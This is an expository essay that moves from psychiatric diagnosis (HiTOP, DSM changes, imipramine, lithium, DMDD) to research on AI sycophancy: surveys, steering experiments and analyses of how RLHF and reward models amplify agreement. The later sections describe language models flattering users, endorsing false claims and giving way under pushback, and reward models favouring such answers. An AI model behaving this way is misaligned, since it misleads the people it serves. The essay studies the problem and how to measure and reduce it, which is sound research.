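The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers introduced in 2017, uses statistics to group symptoms that tend to occur in the same people. The groups form several levels. Depression and generalized anxiety fall under "distress", phobias and panic fall under "fear", and both of these belong to a broader "internalizing" group. Each group is a dimension on which a patient receives a score, whereas the DSM gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. On this view, someone who meets the DSM criteria for both depression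 and generalized anxiety disorder has a high score for distress, and doctors need not explain why one person has two illnesses.

HiTOP describes overlapping disorders better than the DSM does, but symptoms that occur together need not have the same cause. Fried gives the example of fish, which biologists grouped by superficial resemblance even though a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish. A group based only on symptoms could be just as misleading about causes, whether it came from a committee or a statistical model.

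### The position in 2026

Fried argues that looking for the one correct list of disorders is a mistake. Like Kendler, Zachar and Craver, he treats disorders as clusters of properties with blurred edges. Researchers can discover which problems go together, but he thinks they have to impose the boundaries between diagnoses. He expects different boundaries to suit different purposes, such as billing and the search for mechanisms.

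To show what a map of such clusters might look like, Fried used 29 measures from a study of 1,193 students, including perfectionism, feeling loved, childhood adversity and alcohol use. The students with the worst depression tended to lie in the same region of the map, but no clear border separated them from everyone else. He offers this only as an illustration, and a sample of students could not settle where the borders between disorders lie. His account makes sense of many familiar difficulties, including low kappas and patients with several diagnoses. But it predicts messy data, so it is less clear what result would count against it. Fried concludes that psychiatry needs stronger theories of why problems cluster, much as biologists needed evolution to make sense of species.

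The APA is also moving away from a single list of yes-or-no diagnoses. Its committee on the future of the manual published its plans in January 2026. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts:

- the patient's circumstances, including living conditions, daily functioning and quality of life
- biological factors, including any useful biomarkers
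- the diagnosis, which a doctor could make more or less specific
- features that occur across many diagnoses

The committee also proposed changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific", and by May *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reported the new name as settled. The plan combines ideas from most of the critics. The biological part reflects the search for causes, while the last part resembles the dimensions of HiTOP. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists candidate biomarkers such as genetic risk scores and a subtype of depression linked to inflammation. The plan does not yet specify causes, but the committee proposes a process for adding such findings as evidence accumulates.

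The next edition of the DSM will be an online document that the APA can update more easily than a book, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, but the APA has set no strict timetable. Doctors still use DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of DSM-5, and argue about individual entries. DSM-5-TR has no separate diagnosis for postpartum psychosis, so doctors diagnose a mood disorder or a brief psychotic disorder and note that it began around childbirth. *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, by the psychiatrist Mena Mirhom (October 2026), argues that the evidence now supports a separate diagnosis. The evidence from earlier changes is mixed on whether such a change would alter anyone's care.

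### Panic disorder and imipramine

Around 1960 the psychiatrist Donald Klein was trying out imipramine, then a new antidepressant, on patients at Hillside Hospital in New York. Some of them had sudden attacks of terror and would run to the nurses' station, convinced they were dying. After a few weeks on imipramine, these patients told Klein they felt no better, but the nurses noticed that the patients no longer ran to the station. The attacks had stopped, although the patients still dreaded another and avoided places where one might happen.

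Most psychiatrists at the time regarded panic as an extreme degree of ordinary anxiety. Klein reasoned that if they were right, a drug strong enough to stop panic should also have relieved milder anxiety. It had not, so he concluded that panic was a different condition. DSM-III followed him by dividing the old category of anxiety neurosis into panic disorder and generalized anxiety disorder.

A handful of hospital patients is thin support for a new category, but Klein and his colleagues later tested the idea in a larger trial. In 1983 Charlotte Zitrin, Klein and others reported on 218 people with phobias who took imipramine or a placebo alongside psychotherapy. Imipramine did better than the placebo in patients who also had spontaneous panic attacks, but not in patients with a simple phobia and no such attacks. Because both groups were in the same trial, this is good evidence that the distinction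 mattered to treatment.

But the trial did not include people with generalized anxiety disorder, the other half of the category that DSM-III had split. In 1993 Karl Rickels and colleagues tested imipramine in a trial of 230 patients with that disorder. Among those who completed eight weeks, 73% of the imipramine group improved at least moderately, compared with 47% of the placebo group. So the drug that had led Klein to separate panic from other anxiety also helped with generalized anxiety. Panic disorder stayed in the manual, partly because researchers had found other differences by then. For example, infusions of sodium lactate bring on attacks in many people with panic disorder but in few healthy people.

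The category came from a response to treatment and proved useful, but response to imipramine turned out to be a poor way to mark its boundary. Klein could not have learned this from his original patients, because he had seen the drug's effect on the anxiety that surrounds panic attacks but not its effect on chronic anxiety in people without panic attacks. Someone who splits a model failure in two because a fix worked on only one part should also try the fix on cases well outside both parts.

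### Lithium and the border of schizophrenia

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported giving lithium to ten patients with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with chronic depression. All ten manic patients improved, some dramatically. Several of the patients with schizophrenia became calmer, but their hallucinations and delusions remained, and the depressed patients did not change. Cade had few patients and no control group, so the result was only a promising lead.

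Better evidence came from Denmark, where Poul Christian Baastrup and colleagues ran a trial, published in 1970, of 84 women who were doing well on lithium for manic depression or recurrent depression. They secretly switched 39 of the women to a placebo, and 21 of those relapsed over the next five months. None of the 45 who stayed on lithium relapsed. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania the same year.

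By then the disagreement between New York and London had come to matter for treatment, though neither the patients nor the border between the two disorders had changed. When the main drug for both disorders was chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, a manic patient whom an American doctor misdiagnosed with schizophrenia would often have received much the same medication as one diagnosed correctly. Once lithium was available, the same mistake could deprive the patient of a drug that prevented relapse.

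American doctors did change where they drew the line between schizophrenia and mood disorders. Andrew Stoll and colleagues examined the records of six North American psychiatric hospitals and found that schizophrenia fell from 27% of diagnoses in 1976 to 9% in 1989. Major mood disorders, which include bipolar disorder, rose from 10% in 1972 to 44% in 1990. Lithium gave doctors a reason to look for mania, but it doesn't explain the whole change. DSM-III narrowed the definition of schizophrenia midway through this period, and new antidepressants gave doctors reasons to look for depression too.

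The distinction between mania and schizophrenia also didn't matter for every drug. In 1972 Robert Prien and colleagues compared lithium with chlorpromazine in 255 newly admitted manic patients. Chlorpromazine worked better for the most agitated patients, at least in the first weeks, and about as well as lithium for the rest. A doctor who needed to calm a violently excited patient that night could reasonably use chlorpromazine before deciding between the two diagnoses. The diagnosis mattered more when choosing the patient's treatment for the following years.

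### One treatment for several anxiety disorders

By the 2000s psychologists had separate treatment manuals for each of the main anxiety disorders, and a therapist who wanted to treat all of them had to train in several. The psychologist David Barlow and his colleagues at Boston University suspected this was unnecessary, because they thought people with different anxiety disorders shared an underlying tendency to have strong negative emotions and try to escape them. Their Unified Protocol therefore teaches patients to notice emotions, think about them more flexibly, and stop avoiding them. It also includes exposure, in which patients deliberately face feelings and situations they fear.

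In a trial published in 2017, Barlow's group randomly assigned 223 patients to the Unified Protocol, the standard protocol for their disorder, or a waiting list. Each patient's main diagnosis was panic disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or social anxiety disorder. The researchers randomized patients within each diagnosis so that all three groups had a similar mix of disorders. Interviewers who did not know which treatment a patient had received then rated the severity of the main disorder from 0 to 8.

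| | Unified Protocol | Disorder-specific protocol | Waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 88 | 91 | 44 |
| Average severity before treatment | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average severity after treatment | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| No longer met criteria for main diagnosis | 64% | 57% | 27% |
| Completed treatment (at least 75% of sessions) | 88% | 69% | Not applicable |

The researchers had decided beforehand to call the two treatments equivalent if they could be confident that the difference between them was smaller than 0.75 points. They estimated a difference of 0.25 points in favour of the specific protocols, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.75, which only just fits within the limit. Six months later, the estimated difference was 0.16 points, and its interval was further inside the limit.

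On this evidence, one treatment can serve patients with four different diagnoses about as well as four separate treatments, but this does not show that the four disorders are one. The comparison averaged over all four, with about twenty patients per diagnosis in each treatment group, so the trial could have missed a clear advantage of the specific protocol for one disorder. The protocols also had a lot in common, since all were forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. Barlow's centre developed the Unified Protocol, but it also developed three of the four specific protocols, which makes simple favouritism a less likely explanation for the result.

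The result still weakens the assumption that a finer diagnosis must lead to a better remedy. The patients had, on average, more than two diagnoses besides the main one, and a therapist using the Unified Protocol did not have to decide which to treat first. Diagnosis may remain useful for other decisions, such as which patients need medication or urgent care. For example, the researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia because those patients needed different treatment first.

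### A new diagnosis for irritable children

In child psychiatry, reformers introduced a category in the hope of changing treatment. Doctors once considered bipolar disorder rare before adolescence. But in the United States, the rate of recorded diagnoses in children rose from about 25 per 100,000 office visits in 1994–95 to 1,003 in 2002–03, according to *Controversies concerning the diagnosis and treatment of bipolar disorder in children*. The adult rate nearly doubled over the same period. Many of the children took antipsychotics, which can have serious side effects and whose long-term safety in children remains uncertain.

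Bipolar disorder normally comes in episodes, but many of these children were irritable almost all the time and had frequent, severe outbursts. Research at NIMH also indicated that they did not usually develop bipolar disorder as adults. The DSM-5 task force therefore created disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (DMDD), partly to give doctors an alternative to the bipolar diagnosis and so reduce the use of antipsychotics. *Stigmatizing attitudes toward Disruptive Mood Dysregulation Disorder (DMDD) in parents vs. non-parents* quotes Allen Frances, who had chaired the DSM-IV task force, as saying that "the idea of turning temper tantrums into a mental disorder is terrible".

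The field trials had already raised doubts. Kappa for DMDD was 0.49 at a centre in Colorado, where most patients were in hospital, but 0.11 and 0.06 at two centres that mainly saw outpatients. The researchers suggested that clinicians recognize the disorder more reliably when it is severe and they can watch the child over time. Most doctors using the diagnosis, however, would see children briefly in an office.

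Findling, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Trends and Prescription Patterns in Disruptive Mood Dysregulation Disorder*, used electronic health records to identify 14,157 young people with DMDD or bipolar disorder. The share of young patients receiving treatment for DMDD rose from 0.08% in 2016 to 0.35% in 2018, while the share for bipolar disorder fell from 0.42% in 2015 to 0.36% in 2018. The reform seems to have reduced bipolar diagnoses somewhat. But DMDD gained 0.27 percentage points and bipolar disorder lost only 0.06, so most children with the new diagnosis probably would not have received a bipolar diagnosis without it.

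Prescribing did not follow the plan. Doctors prescribed antipsychotics to 59% of the young people with DMDD, compared with 51% of those with bipolar disorder. They prescribed some kind of psychiatric medication to 82% of the DMDD group and 69% of the bipolar group.

These figures do not prove that the new diagnosis increased prescribing. The young people with DMDD had more additional diagnoses and more hospital stays, so they may already have been more seriously ill, and Findling and colleagues could not observe what the same patients would have received without the new diagnosis. But a child whose diagnosis changes from bipolar disorder to DMDD still has the same outbursts, and DMDD had no established drug treatment when it was added to the manual. A doctor who had been prescribing an antipsychotic to control those outbursts therefore had little reason to stop.

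## Whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several

When DSM-III split anxiety neurosis into panic disorder and generalised anxiety disorder, psychiatrists could test whether the two responded to different treatments. Sycophancy may need to be split too, because if false agreement, flattery and uncritical comfort are different failures, the cause of one may not explain the others.

### What researchers count as sycophancy

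*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023 and sorted the behaviours they described by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. It then divided positions into factual claims and opinions, and personal responses into those about traits and those about emotions. The table shows how many papers covered each of the resulting eight types, with some papers covering several.

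| What the model responds to | Open form | Papers | Indirect form | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A factual claim | Endorses the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| An opinion | Adopts the user's view | 30 | Frames or omits evidence to favour it | 16 |
| The user's traits | Praises the user's ability or work | 12 | Defers, or lowers its standards | 1 |
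| The user's emotions | Endorses feelings whether or not they are warranted | 11 | Avoids unwelcome feedback | 5 |

Most of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns open agreement, especially on questions with a checkable answer. Few of these papers measured other forms, such as a chatbot giving vague encouragement to someone with a weak business plan.

Benchmarks for different types of sycophancy can also rank the same models in opposite ways. SycEval measures whether a model changes its answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user disputes them. ELEPHANT compares how much models and people validate the user, avoid being direct and accept the user's framing when responding to requests for advice. Ye and colleagues report that Google's Gemini models were the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

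Different versions of Gemini may account for part of the reversal. SycEval also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which it calls "progressive sycophancy", although most users would welcome them. But the reversal is easier to explain if holding to a fact under pressure and being frank with someone who wants comfort are separate abilities than if sycophancy is a single trait that both benchmarks measure well.

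### How far experts agree

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had written about sycophancy or a related subject, 47 of whom had papers in the review. Among all respondents, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The respondents then rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

Experts gave the highest average rating, 2.13, to abandoning a correct answer after the user objects. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. Experts rated open and indirect support for a user's position about equally (1.13 and 1.20), but when the behaviour was directed at the user as a person, they rated open forms much higher than indirect ones (1.15 and 0.14). So they tended to count a slanted summary of the evidence as sycophantic but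 not softened criticism, though either could mislead the user.

To measure how far individual experts agreed, Ye and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which does for ratings on a scale roughly what kappa does for diagnoses:

ICC = variation between behaviours / total variation in the ratings

For a single expert the ICC was 0.184, so only about 18% of the total variation in ratings came from which behaviour was being rated. That total includes differences between experts who rated the same behaviour. For the average of all 106 experts the ICC was 0.960. The second figure follows from the first because averaging cancels out individual differences. The average of *k* raters has a reliability of *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC), which comes to 0.96 for 106. Another panel of this size would probably put the behaviours in nearly the same order, even though any two of its members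 might disagree about a particular case.

Only the lower of the two figures is evidence that the concept is fragmented. Ye and colleagues treat the gap between them as the evidence, but a panel this large would produce a high average reliability even from quite weak individual agreement. The low figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Nine of the 24 behaviours were honest or neutral, such as correcting the user's errors, and the researchers reversed the scores for these nine before the analysis, so that −2 became +2. This moved them closer to the sycophantic behaviours and so reduced the variation between behaviours. Undoing the reversal, using the published means and standard deviations, raises the single-expert ICC to about 0.33.

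That is still low for people who study the subject. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about how to read the scale, since the ratings varied most for honest behaviours and five respondents said they were unsure what its negative end meant.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, think one rule can hold the category together. They call a response sycophantic if it meets three conditions:

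- The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or self-image.
- The model's response shifts towards it.
- The shift makes the response less truthful, less independent or less willing to correct the user.

This rule excludes ordinary politeness and agreement with a user who is right. It covers flattery and omission when they cause this kind of harm. But it groups behaviours by the harm they do, so it does not identify a cause, just as the term "fever" does not.

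The third condition also requires judgement in the cases where judges agree least. Schessl (2026), in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, had two AI models judge samples of 50 conversations. The models agreed closely on whether a chatbot had given way in a debate (kappa 0.88), but much less on whether it had gone along with a false premise (kappa 0.36).

### What users notice

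Users may group these behaviours differently from experts. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rate its behaviour. They used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, and ended up with eight questions in three groups, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

The groups differed in how they related to trust. People who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two of the studies. Those who found it excited trusted it slightly more (0.24 and 0.25), and uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. A developer who lowered a chatbot's total sycophancy score by making it less excited could therefore lose some of its users' trust without reducing uncritical agreement. The experts in Ye and colleagues'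 survey did not regard excitement as sycophantic, giving it an average rating of −0.16.

But Rehani and colleagues also found that the three groups overlap. Although a three-factor statistical model fitted the ratings better than a one-factor model, a general factor common to all eight questions accounted for an estimated 70% of the variation in total scores in one study and 61% in the next. The ratings can be interpreted as measuring either one broad trait or three narrower ones, and a similar ambiguity arises with depression and anxiety.

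The design of the studies probably increased this overlap. The researchers instructed some chatbots to be both agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user, so people who saw more agreement usually saw more flattery too. Ratings of conversations also can't show whether the same process inside a model produced the agreement and the flattery.

### Finding a behaviour inside a model

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations that went with three behaviours: sycophantic agreement with a false claim, genuine agreement with a true one, and exaggerated praise of the user. Their method, known as difference-in-means, has three steps:

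1. Write many short exchanges about arithmetic and simple facts, varying separately whether the user's claim is true and whether the reply contains praise.
2. Run the exchanges through the model and record the activations in a given layer.
3. Average the activations for exchanges that show the behaviour, and subtract the average for exchanges that do not.

The result is a direction for that behaviour. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in exchanges with praise and (1, 2) in exchanges without it. The direction would be (4, 0), because the first number is 4 higher on average with praise and the second is the same.

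A direction is useful only if it can pick out the behaviour in other exchanges. To test this, the researchers scored each exchange by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. They then calculated how often an exchange with the behaviour scored higher than one without it. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a direction that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement both had AUROCs above 0.97.

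The angle between the two agreement directions also changed from layer to layer. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but this had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. The model seems to represent agreement first and only later distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood. After layer 30 the similarity partly recovered. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

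### Steering one behaviour at a time

A model can represent two behaviours differently without using the difference when it writes. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model was answering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α should increase the behaviour, and a negative α should reduce it. The table gives the average effect across layers, in percentage points.

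| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
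| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering a model towards false agreement had little effect on its praise, which is good evidence that agreement and praise are separate behaviours.

The evidence for two kinds of agreement is weaker, because before steering the models already agreed with essentially all of the true claims and almost none of the false ones. If a single mechanism controlled all agreement, turning it up would mainly increase agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Turning it down would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones was already close to zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so a single mechanism would have given much the same results.

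Their tests on harder material are more informative. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before any steering, which left room for change in both directions. Steering the model along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. The ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

When a user kept pressing a false belief over a longer conversation, the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions produced similar increases in the number of times the model reversed itself (0.14 and 0.10). The two kinds of agreement seem only partly separate, so factual sycophancy could still be an excess of ordinary updating.

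Other researchers have raised or lowered "sycophancy" as a whole by steering along one direction, but this does not show that it is one behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from a mixture of false agreement and praise will point partly towards each, so steering along it can change both even if the model handles them separately.

### Three reasons to agree

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy by the apparent motive for agreeing. The researchers wrote system prompts for three characters: one who agrees out of warmth, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict. Google's Gemma-2-9B then played each character, and a neutral one, in 948 situations where someone was under social pressure to agree. In one situation, a manager presents misleading quarterly results and asks for approval.

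The replies were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini tried to identify which character had produced each reply, choosing among these four and a fifth that was deliberately unsycophantic. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognized the approval-seeking character in 72% of cases but the conflict-avoiding one in only 18.7%, just below chance. Inside the model, however, a simple classifier separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

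The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because the classifier may have learned to tell three descriptions apart. The prompt contained a full description of the character, and Jain and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of it, before the model replied.

They tried to rule this out with 80 new scenarios that described no character, and a new classifier still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario. In one, a vulnerable person wanted reassurance; in another, agreement could bring a promotion; and in the third, a hostile person threatened retaliation. The classifier could therefore have succeeded by recognizing the situation rather than the mode.

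A better test was to train the classifier on the characters and apply it to the scenarios without them. At layer 18, it did no better than chance until the researchers corrected for the overall shift caused by the character descriptions. After the correction, its accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. So the model represents something that the warm character and the vulnerable friend have in common. That could be a disposition to agree for the sake of harmony, or just the shared topic of comfort and closeness. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations rather than motives.

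Their other results suggest that the modes have a lot in common. The strongest part of the change from the neutral character accounted for about 40% of its variation and was nearly the same for all three modes. They also disabled attention heads, the components that move information between words, one at a time. Of the 96 they tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, but none was specific to either of the other two. Removing the directions specific to a mode had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. On this evidence, from a single model, the three modes look more like variations on one behaviour than three separate failures.

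### From separate representations to separate kinds

A model needs to represent many things to predict text, so its activations will differ with the language, the topic, the tone and probably most other distinctions a researcher could label. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per layer for each word or piece of a word, and a classifier could probably use them to separate false agreement about arithmetic from false agreement about capital cities. Few people would call these different failures. Testing the classifier on new examples helps rule out chance patterns, but it doesn't show that the distinction helps explain or fix the failure.

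Steering is a stricter test because the direction has to change what the model does. But even behaviours that a researcher can steer separately may have the same cause in training. For example, if raters tend to choose whichever answer pleases them, preference training could strengthen both false agreement and praise, even if the model represents them separately.

In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that sycophancy comes primarily from a common cause, RLHF or similar preference training. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, and since the experts disagreed about what sycophancy includes, some may have been thinking of different behaviours when they answered.

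If the same raters did encourage both, flattery and false agreement would be two problems for someone steering a finished model but one for a developer planning the next training run. A researcher could test whether they did by training two copies of a model on comparisons that differ only in how often raters preferred false agreement, then measuring how much each copy flatters users. If the copy trained on less agreement also flattered less, the two behaviours would probably have a common cause in training. Steering a finished model cannot show whether they do. Without such a test, an explanation of sycophancy is reliable only for the behaviour its authors measured, which in most of the papers Ye and colleagues reviewed was open agreement with a user's error.

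## Sycophancy as a result of biased preference data

Most papers on sycophancy study open agreement with a user's error, and the usual explanation for that behaviour blames the people who compare answers during training. The explanation makes three claims:

1. When other qualities are equal, raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user.
2. The reward model learns this preference accurately.
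3. Training against the reward model makes agreement more common than it was before.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For instance, if raters preferred correct answers but the reward model still came to favour agreement, the second claim would be false and "reward hacking" would be a better name for the failure.

### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the researchers examined the feedback next.

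They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had released, in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, which was more assertive, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the raters' choice from these labels:

probability that raters prefer answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

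Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. The function σ turns the weighted total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user but was otherwise equal would be chosen at most about 56% of the time. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from its training, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

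This correlation is evidence of a mild preference for agreement, but it doesn't establish that agreement itself caused the preference. Users are often right, so agreement and accuracy tend to go together. The statistical model controls for this by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but the control is only as good as GPT-4's judgments of which answer was truthful.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, prepared three replies to a user who stated it: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for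 the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception and kept the one that a similar preference model scored highest, while the plain corrections gave no details. The preference model may have been rewarding a fuller, better-written answer.

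The researchers also asked five crowd workers to choose between each sycophantic answer and the explained correction, without using the internet. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because none of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, the experiment measured how well independent people can spot a persuasive falsehood, not how much people like hearing that they are right. Either problem would bias the comparisons, but fact-checking would help more with raters who miss falsehoods than with raters who like being told they are right.

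Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the preference model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimization. When Sharma and colleagues raised N to 32, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but its feedback on users' arguments became more biased. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased.

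They also put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the preference model scored it. Best-of-N sampling gave less sycophantic answers with this change than with the ordinary preference model. So the ordinary model was scoring less truthful answers above more truthful ones that were available, even where selecting by its scores reduced sycophancy overall.

### How training amplifies a preference

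Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training against a reward model should increase agreement. They assume the usual objective for RLHF, which is to raise the reward while staying close to the starting model. The starting model here is the assistant as it was just before RLHF, so it has usually been through instruction tuning already. If training met the objective perfectly, every answer would get a new probability:

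new probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore weights each answer by exp(βr), and answers with above-average weights become more common.

Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If the average weight is 2 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones, the agreeing answers count for 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the correcting ones for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, for a total of 1.3. After training, the model agrees 0.6/1.3 of the time, or about 46%.

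In general, if the starting model agrees with probability p, and the average weights are m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones,

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the example, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.3, or 16 percentage points. Agreement rises when m₁ > m₀ and falls when m₁ < m₀. The size of the change also depends on p. With the same weights, a model that agreed 1% of the time would go up to only about 2%, and a model that never agreed would still never agree.

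A preference as mild as the one in Anthropic's data could have a large effect under strong training. Reward modeling usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference in reward. That difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If raters chose agreement 56% of the time, it would be ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Under the simplifying assumption that all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, agreement would rise from 30% to 35% with β = 1 and to 59% with β = 5.

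When rewards vary between answers of the same kind, as they do in practice, stronger training can even reverse the effect. A few very high rewards can dominate m₁ and m₀, which are averages of exponentials. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 10. With β = 0.1, agreement would rise from 30% to about 32%. With β = 1, the few high-reward corrections would push agreement below 1%. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers could have the opposite effect. If we know only that a reward model favours agreement on average, we can therefore predict the effect of weak training, but not of strong training.

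### From comparisons to a biased reward

To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a measure called the mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. The statistic is the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer

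The other comparisons matter less because a choice between two agreeing answers does not show whether raters like agreement. If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, B equals the difference between the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. A positive B then means that weak training will increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that an imperfect reward model will still favour agreement if B exceeds a margin that grows with the model's average error.

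The reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. If 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time, raters prefer agreement in about 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

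B can also be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, because it measures a preference for whatever the user believes. So collecting equal numbers of comparisons from left-wing and right-wing users would not remove it.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Suppose a developer wants to keep everything else that RLHF teaches but stop it from making the model more sycophantic. Among all the models that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. To get it, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong:

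λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β, or 0 if m₁ is not larger than m₀

In the subtraction example, with β = 1, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. It halves the weight of every agreeing answer, so their average weight falls from 2 to 1. They now contribute 0.3 of a total weight of 1, so the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty does not change how the model ranks two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, relative to each other.

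The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take too much computation in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Both versions require a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether their penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one would.

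### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user than to accurate ones. They used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

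So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and training against them could increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others. The proportion is uncertain because the two instructions could have produced answers that differed in length or warmth as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. All three reward models were also small compared with those that large companies use.

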